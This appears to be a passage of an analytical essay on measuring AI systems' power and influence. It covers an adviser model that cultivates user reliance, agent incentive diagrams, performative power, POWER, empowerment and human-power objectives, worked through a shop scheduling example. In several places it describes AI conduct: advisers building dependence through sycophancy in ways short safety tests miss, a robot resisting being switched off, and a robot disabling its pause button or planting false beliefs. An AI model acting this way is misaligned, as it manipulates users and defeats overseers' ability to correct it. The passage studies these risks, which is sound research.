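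After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Within three weeks, the share had risen to 60 percent. The researchers were behaving a little like an adaptive system, and an AI system rewarded for raising a subject could make such adjustments every day.

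### Advice that increases reliance on advice

Velez and colleagues used a chatbot to try to change an opinion, but did not instruct it to make people rely on it more. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can increase people's reliance on it. He challenges the old idea that an AI system that can only answer questions is safe because people are free to ignore the answers.

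In the model, ε is the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice. A driver with ε = 0.3 takes the recommended turn three times in ten, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. In Simon's employment model, the two sides fixed the zone of acceptance before work began. Here the adviser's own messages change ε:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

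The growth rate η measures how strongly a message builds reliance, and it acts only on the share that doesn't yet follow the advice. The decay rate δ measures how fast old reliance fades. If reliance ε starts at 0.1 and η is 0.1, ε after the first round is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19 without decay. With a decay rate of 0.05, it is 0.095 + 0.09 = 0.185.

| Round | Share with no decay | Share with decay of 0.05 |
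| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Long run | 1 | 0.67 |

The long-run share is η ÷ (η + δ), or 0.1 ÷ 0.15 in the last column, regardless of the starting share.

### What the person can guarantee and what the adviser can change

Oberman defines the two parties' power differently. The person's power is what she can still secure whatever the adviser says. For a goal *u*, a situation *x* and a share ε, it is

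$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\; V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

She chooses the best plan π that ignores the adviser's messages, the adviser chooses the messages σ that are worst for her, and *V* is how well she then achieves the goal. Her power is the set of these values, one for each goal she might have. The adviser's power is the largest change it could make, relative to her default course, in how she divides her time among situations and actions.

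Suppose a student can do a hard exercise worth 1 to her or an easy one worth 0, and without advice she always does the hard one. If ε is 0.3, an adviser that recommends the easy exercise gets her to do it three times in ten. She can guarantee herself 0.7 per round on average, and the adviser's power is 0.3.

The two measures don't always correspond. For example, an adviser can have power over which of two equally fast routes a driver takes without weakening her guarantee of arriving on time.

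An adviser that always recommends the hard exercise does the student no harm. She does that exercise every time, as she would have without the advice, so by Dahl's measure the advice has no effect. But she can still guarantee only 0.7, because the adviser could start recommending the easy exercise. Oberman's overall index of disempowerment accounts for the adviser's good behavior, which brings the loss back to zero here. He keeps the lower guarantee separately, as a way to measure power that the adviser has but isn't using.

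He proves that as ε rises, the person's guarantee never rises and the adviser's power never falls. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do. If the adviser could only say "easy" but wanted the student to do the hard exercise, her growing obedience would reduce the adviser's power.

### When building reliance pays

The adviser in the model is rewarded for the user's approval, not for power itself. Users who rely on it more approve more, by α for each unit of ε. Each round it can give the most helpful answer or *cultivate* by sending a message that builds reliance but earns *c* less approval in that round. The discount factor γ sets how much approval in the next round counts relative to approval in this one.

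With no decay and no reliance yet, one cultivating message costs *c* and adds αη to the approval in every later round. Those additions are worth αηγ ÷ (1 − γ) in total, so cultivating pays when

$$\gamma > \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c}$$

Oberman's example sets α = 1, *c* = 0.1 and η = 0.01, so the threshold is 0.1 ÷ 0.11, or about 0.91. An adviser with γ = 0.9 always gives the helpful answer. One with γ = 0.95 and no limit on the relationship cultivates for 64 rounds and stops when ε is about 0.47. By then, so little behavior is left to win over that another message wouldn't be worth sending.

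If a memory reset returns ε to zero at the end of each session and γ stays at 0.95, a cultivating message in the first round of a fifteen-round session adds 0.0973 in later approval, which is less than the 0.1 deducted for sending it. In a sixteen-round session, it adds 0.1020. The best policy therefore switches from never cultivating to cultivating when the session becomes one round longer, even though the adviser and its reward are unchanged. A safety test that used only short sessions would miss this switch.

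The switch is abrupt, but its immediate effect is very small. Over sixteen rounds, cultivating is worthwhile only once, and doing so raises ε from 0 to 0.01. The exact number of rounds also depends on values Oberman chose for illustration.

His assumption that cultivating reduces approval matters more. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies increased users' trust in a system, preference for it and dependence on it. If people like the messages that build reliance at least as much as the helpful ones, *c* is zero or negative. Cultivating then benefits any adviser that gives some weight to the future, even in a session of two rounds.

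### What a cap or a reset protects

A check at launch protects very little in this model. An inspector might verify that no message can change behavior by more than the current ε, but ε keeps rising, so every later message also passes, even if it changes behavior by more than the limit at launch.

A permanent cap on ε limits how much of her guarantee the person loses. With a cap of 0.1, the student can always secure at least 0.9 per round. Oberman's general bound on the total loss, the cap divided by (1 − γ)², is much weaker. With the same cap and γ = 0.95, the bound is 40, although the most anyone could lose is 20. The bound is informative only if the cap is below 1 − γ, which is 0.05 here.

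A cap also doesn't undo the effects of earlier advice. Suppose an adviser tells a student every month to drop out of her course, she has a one-in-ten chance of following the advice each time, and she can't re-enroll. The chance that she is still enrolled is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, after ten months and 4 percent after thirty, although ε never exceeded 0.1. An adviser below the cap also still has a reason to cultivate more influence.

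A reset after few enough rounds removes that reason to cultivate, if *c* is positive and ε really returns to zero. If the adviser cultivates for another reason, such as a badly designed reward, the reset doesn't limit its influence within a session. With η = 0.1, fourteen cultivating messages raise ε from 0 to 0.77 by the fifteenth round. Neither a reset nor the cap can re-enroll the student or restore skills that people lose by not using them.

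The word "memory" is also misleading, because engineers can erase an assistant's memory of a user, but ε describes the user's habits. A driver who has followed directions for a year will probably keep following them after her phone's data about her is erased. Oberman allows for a reset that leaves ε above zero, and notes that influence can then stay high. For the reset to work as intended, users would need breaks long enough for their reliance to fade.

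### Users who reason and goals that change

People in Oberman's model either follow the advice or act as if they hadn't heard it. The model doesn't cover his example of a driver who hears a recommended turn, infers that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. He shows that someone who can use the messages in this way can guarantee at least as much as someone who can't, since she can also ignore them. The two guarantees are equal when ε is 0 or 1. It is an open question whether hers always falls as ε rises between those values.

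But reasoning isn't a complete defense. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory recommends. In the model, a sycophantic chatbot can still draw her into a delusion, even if it makes only true statements. Telling her that the chatbot is sycophantic makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. She is persuaded rather than obedient, so ε doesn't measure this effect on her.

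Oberman also keeps the person's goals fixed. Suppose a student wants to be a violinist, but after a year of conversations with an AI adviser she wants to be an accountant and is well on the way to becoming one. She may have lost a great deal if judged by her original goal, but nothing if judged by her new one. Oberman leaves such cases for future work. Lukes regarded shaping people's wants as a form of power. This form is especially hard to detect because the student has no complaint.

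## Power measures and causal-effect measures in AI safety

Oberman's adviser could have power over a student without using it, and a record of the adviser's effects would not reveal that power. Simpler systems raise the same problem. Suppose the shop's owner installs an AI system that sets the employee's hours each week. It can leave the schedule as it was, add a four-hour late shift, or cut an eight-hour day. It leaves the schedule unchanged for a year.

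Without the system, the same schedule would have rolled over from week to week. Measured against that default baseline, the system's effect on his hours is zero, although its degree of responsibility for each week's schedule is 1, because another choice would have changed it. Most people would still say that it has power over his hours. A causal model of the shop already contains two equations:

$$\text{Schedule} := \text{Action} \qquad\qquad \text{Action} := \pi(\text{Sales})$$

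The first equation gives the result of each action. The second contains the system's decision rule, π, which has returned "leave it alone" 52 times. If we have both equations, it isn't obvious what we would gain by adding that the system is powerful.

### Incentives to control a variable

Instead of using the word "power", one can ask which variables an AI system has reason to influence. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this in *Agent Incentives* with *causal influence diagrams*. These are graphs of a causal model in which some variables are decisions an agent makes and others are utilities, the quantities it tries to maximize.

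A variable has *value of control* if the agent could expect more utility by choosing that variable's equation for itself. This includes things the agent can't affect. A scheduling system that maximizes sales would benefit from controlling the weather. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a narrower concept, the *instrumental control incentive*. To test for one on a variable *X*, we keep the agent's best decision but give *X* the value it would have had under some other decision, *d*. The agent has the incentive if this changes its expected utility, whichever of its optimal policies it follows:

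$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U]$$

Their main example is a system that recommends posts and maximizes clicks. With some invented numbers, let post A make a reader angry and post B leave her calm, and let the chances of a click be:

| | If she is calm | If she is angry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post A | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Post B | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The system shows post A, which gets a click with probability 0.7. If the reader saw post A but stayed as calm as post B would have left her, the probability would be 0.5. Post A's effect on her mood adds the other 0.2, so the system has an incentive to control her mood. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding such a system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the reader's original opinions. That model would score post A at 0.5 and post B at 0.6, so the system would show post B.

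They also prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. A designer who knows the causal structure can check this before she has any numbers, but the check doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger. A path shows only that at least one system with this diagram would have the incentive.

A system can affect something it has no incentive to control. The scheduling system might assign the employee late shifts that keep him from ever putting his daughter to bed. If her bedtime makes no difference to sales, the system has no incentive to control it, and the harm is a side effect.

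Ward and colleagues link these incentives to what an agent intends. Their graphical test for intention is the same as the test for an instrumental control incentive. In one of their examples, a robot resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. If something guaranteed that nobody would switch it off, it would not need to resist, so it intends to stay on. Causes and utilities are enough to describe an AI system that, like this robot, seeks control over its own off switch.

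### How far a firm could move its users

A measure can have "power" in its name and still be entirely causal. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm could change the behavior of the people who use its platform:

$$P = \max_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big[d(z_i,\, z_i^{f})\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of users, $z_i$ is what user *i* does now, $z_i^{f}$ is what she would do if the firm took action *f*, and *d* is the distance between the two. For each action we average this distance over all users, and *P* is the largest of these averages. Suppose a video site could get half its viewers to watch 20 more minutes of news a day and the other half to watch 20 fewer. The average effect on viewing would be zero, but *P* would be at least 20 minutes, because changes in opposite directions don't cancel out.

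The formula covers every action the firm could take, so the scheduling system has a performative power of 8 hours even if it never cuts a day. An "effect of zero" therefore describes only the action the system took, since the other actions it could have taken would have had nonzero effects.

The effect of any one action gives a lower bound on *P*. Hardt and colleagues took a published estimate from search advertising, in which an advertisement got 0.0048 more clicks per showing in the first position than in the second, an increase of 21 percent over the second position's average of about 0.023. If the advertisements that one person sees don't affect what others click on, the search engine's performative power is at least 0.0048. A regulator can't use one measured effect to show that a firm's power is low, since the firm may have a more effective action that nobody has measured.

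In their model, a firm's performative power also depends on how much better its service is than the users' next best option, and can fall to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. This resembles Emerson's idea that A's power over B grows with B's dependence on A.

The main weakness is that somebody has to choose the set of actions and the measure of distance. If the investigator assumes that the scheduling system would never cut a day and leaves that action out, *P* drops from 8 hours to 4. Hardt and colleagues leave these choices open for real markets. They also warn that power isn't the same as harm, and that inferring one from the other takes further argument.

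### Averages over goals and counts of outcomes

Other researchers start from an agent's abilities. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A goal here is a reward function *R*, which gives every state of the world a score. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from state *s* onward, with later rewards discounted by γ. Power is an average over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of goals the agent might have:

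$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting *R(s)* leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per period. If each of the three schedules gets a random score between 0 and 1, the best of them scores 3/4 on average, so the scheduling system has a POWER of 3/4, compared with 1/2 for a system that could only leave the schedule alone.

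These figures depend on the assumed distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution gives 1 to the usual schedule and 0 to the others, both systems have a POWER of 1. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some distributions give the highest possible score to an agent in a dead end, where it has no choices left. They answer that such distributions are exceptions. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The theorem applies to optimal policies, and the policies AI systems learn in training may not be optimal.

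Their definition also doesn't require bad intent. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out, an agent could seek power in this sense because it selflessly wants to benefit humanity.

*Empowerment* is a measure that leaves out goals altogether. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

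*I(A; S)*, the mutual information, is the number of bits someone could learn about the action by looking at the result. The scheduling system always takes the same action, so its actual behavior gives 0 bits. Empowerment is the most bits that any mix of actions could give. When each action fully determines the result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. The scheduling system can produce three different results, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

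The system would have to choose each schedule a third of the time to reach 1.58 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the mix of choices that achieves the maximum as a device for scoring a state, not as a model of what the agent will do.

Because empowerment leaves out goals, it also leaves out what matters to anyone. A system that can print the schedule in any of 1,000 colors has about 10 bits of empowerment, while one that decides whether to dismiss the employee has 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly prove that an AI assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment may give her control over many things she has no use for, when it could instead have let her achieve any goal she might have.

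### Comparing sets of options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares what agents could do without first turning it into a number. A *lottery* gives a probability for each possible outcome, and $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is the set of lotteries that an agent in position *t* can bring about. Position $t_i$ gives at least as much power as $t_j$ if

$$\mathcal{L}(t_j) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(t_i)$$

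By this definition, the scheduling system would lose power if the owner took away its ability to cut a day. Suppose, though, that one version of the system can only add a late shift or leave the schedule alone, and another can only cut a day or leave the schedule alone. Neither set of options contains the other, so the definition doesn't rank them. Oberman uses a similar partial order and treats POWER and empowerment as two ways of turning it into a number.

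Tarsney also considers definitions that let outcomes swap places, which would make these two versions equal. But he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also reliably predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses two positions like these, here with three possible outcomes:

| What the agent can do | Expected utility if two outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | Expected utility if one outcome is worth 1 and two are worth 0 |
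| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the others equally likely | 1 | 1/2 |
| Raise one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each | 4/5 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, because it mainly needs to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the second. To predict the choice, we need to know something about the agent's goals.

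The difficulty shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power. If it could bring about any outcome with certainty, it would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goals. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to be more useful for predicting AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than for predicting systems in a world where many parties limit each other's power.

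In Tarsney's sense, one person's power doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the toppings.

### The power of the person affected

Instead of measuring an AI system's power, we could measure how much the people around it have. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose this because they want AI systems to increase human power. For a person *h* in state *s*,

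$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

*V* is the probability that the person would achieve goal *g* if she pursued it, given how the AI system behaves. If she can choose any of *k* goals and be certain of achieving it, her power is log₂ *k*. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

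Suppose the employee can ask the scheduling system for any of the three schedules. If it does what he asks, he has 1.58 bits of power. If it leaves the schedule alone whatever he asks, he has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The system's empowerment is 1.58 bits in both cases, because it could produce any of the three schedules. So a change in the system's decision rule can change his power without changing the system's empowerment.

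Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a small simulated grid with a locked door. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The measure requires a list of possible goals and a model of how people choose. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) assumes as an axiom that a person's power depends on how attainable her goals are, not on what they are. So if she loses the ability to visit her parents and gains an equally reliable ability to change her wallpaper, her power stays the same.

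The exponent ζ also makes a large difference. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot would offer a person about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably she picks the one she wants. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot would offer 19 options, and under their model of choice she would get the one she wanted only about 53 percent of the time. With ζ = 5, it would offer about five, and she would get the one she wanted about 83 percent of the time. Whoever chooses ζ has to decide which of these menus gives her more power.

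They also identify behavior that people might not welcome. A robot that considered itself very empowering might disable its own pause button, and a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this measure with empowerment through *goal revelation*, how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. A person's power sets a minimum for goal revelation, and her empowerment sets a maximum. But high goal revelation doesn't guarantee power. If someone secretly rewired an elevator so that every button led to a different wrong floor, an observer who knew the wiring could work out where each passenger wanted to go, but no passenger would get there. In simulations of random environments, the three measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

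### Power over people

These formulas would apply equally to a robot that moves boxes and one that moves people out of their homes. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) focuses on power over people. On Lazar's account, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, A could do otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls A.

The last condition helps determine who has the power. If the shop's owner checks every schedule before it takes effect, she has the power and the system is her tool. If the system learned its own rule and sets hours for thousands of shops faster than anyone can check, Lazar would be willing to say the system itself has power.

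He measures power by its degree (how large and robust its effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life they cover) and its concentration (how many people one party can affect). An effect that hardly matters to any one person can matter a great deal to the group. For example, a chatbot that moved one voter in 500 from one candidate to the other would decide an evenly split election.

Lazar's account covers what the formulas leave out, but it doesn't produce a number, and people will disagree about what counts as a substantial effect or effective control. It is also unclear how a program that always gives the same output for the same input "could do otherwise". One answer is that it would if its inputs or training were different, but that is also true of a thermostat.

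### March's test for the scheduling system

March complained that power added little to predictions once researchers understood how a decision came about. We can test this by predicting the employee's hours for next week.

If we know that the decision rule always returns "leave it alone" and that nobody will change it, we can predict the usual schedule with certainty. Whether the system could also have cut a day doesn't change the prediction. We would predict the same schedule for a system with 1.58 bits of empowerment as for one with 0 bits, so March's verdict applies.

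Now suppose the owner is about to replace the system with a newer version. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that training has given the new version a different goal, and in that case she has no idea which of the available actions it will choose. The probability that it cuts a day next week is then 0.1 × 1/3, or about 3.3 percent. If the system could not cut a day, the probability would be zero, so the prediction now depends on which outcomes the system can reach.

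The figure of 1.58 bits still doesn't help predict whether anyone's hours will be cut. A system that could only choose which of three colors to print the schedule in would have the same empowerment, but it couldn't cut anyone's hours. The list of possible schedules improved the prediction, and the causal model already contained that list in the equation Schedule := Action.

Even a year of identical decisions doesn't establish that the rule behind them is simple. If the rule were "leave the schedule alone unless sales fall by a fifth", the record would look the same until sales fell that far. Someone who knew this rule could predict a cut to the schedule in a recession, but the record alone wouldn't show that a cut was possible.

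Knowing a system's goal does not always reveal its policy. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can maximize watch time either by showing people what they like or by showing them addictive videos. An analyst who knew the goal but not which policy the system had learned would have to consider both possible, even if the system had recommended nothing addictive so far.

### Power as a goal and power as a limit

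March asked whether power explains outcomes, while Turner and Tarsney mainly ask whether AI systems will try to gain power. In their theories, power results from an agent's choices, so the concept could be useless for explaining who wins an argument and still be useful for predicting what an agent will pursue.

For example, suppose an agent will rank the three schedules in a random order, and it can choose now between keeping all three and keeping only the usual one. It does better with all three unless the usual schedule is its favorite. There is a 1/3 chance of that, and the agent is then indifferent, so assume it tosses a coin. It therefore keeps all three with probability 2/3 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 5/6. Someone who knew nothing about its goals could predict this probability from the options alone.

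If we knew an agent's goals, they would predict its behavior better than power does. An agent that wanted a late shift would certainly keep that option, and might give up the ability to cut a day for a trivial reward. The prediction from power is also no more reliable than the assumption that the goals are random. Developers train AI systems toward particular goals, and Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems' goals will be anything like random. He argues that if agents tend to seek power by default, it may be hard to be confident that training has removed the tendency.

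People can also limit power. A bank restricts how much money each clerk can transfer, even clerks with spotless records, without needing to predict which of them will steal. The shop's owner could likewise take away the system's ability to cut a day. If the owner waited for a measured effect, the employee would already have lost a day's pay.

To choose a sensible limit, though, the owner has to know how large the effects are. Removing either the late shift or the cut would reduce the system's empowerment from 1.58 bits to 1 bit. But removing the cut would reduce its performative power from 8 hours to 4, while removing the late shift would leave it at 8. Removing the cut would also prevent the system from giving the employee a day off when he asked for one.

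### Effects, power or a shorthand

Someone who wants to drop the concept of power and keep only causal effects can point out that every formula in this section takes a causal model as its input. The investigator supplies the rest, such as a spread of goals, a distance or a way of deciding which outcomes count as different, and none of this is a further fact about what the system can do. The owner learns more from "it could add four hours or cut eight" than from 3/4 or 1.58 bits, and she can't recover the hours from either number. If she also wants to know what the system has reason to do, she can use Everitt and colleagues' incentives without the concept of power.

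This works well for three schedules, but an AI agent with access to a computer and a bank account has more possible actions than anyone could list. Its developers may not know its decision rule, and a later version may follow a different one. They need a way to say that one agent can do more than another, and set inclusion provides one without a complete forecast. Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a measure of human power for a different reason, which is that it can't use a long list of effects as an objective unless something combines them. Lazar defends the concept on moral grounds. He thinks we could describe the effects of social structures in other terms, but that no other concept describes the relation in which one agent has power over another.

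On a third view, "power" is shorthand for a family of counterfactual effects, one for each action the agent could take. Performative power is the largest of these effects. When there is no noise, empowerment counts the distinct results. Turner's measure averages the best result over many goals, and Tarsney asks whether one family contains another. This explains why the measures can differ on the same system without any being wrong. It also explains why Heitzig and Potham's measure behaves differently, since it varies the person's goal and holds the AI system's rule fixed.

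The shorthand view can also accommodate much of Lazar's account. Whether the owner effectively controls the system depends on whether its actions would change if she told it to stop, which is another counterfactual effect. If they would, she can protect the employee in a way she couldn't if the system ignored her, even though the usual schedule appears every week in both cases. The equations don't settle whether anyone should have that much control over his hours.
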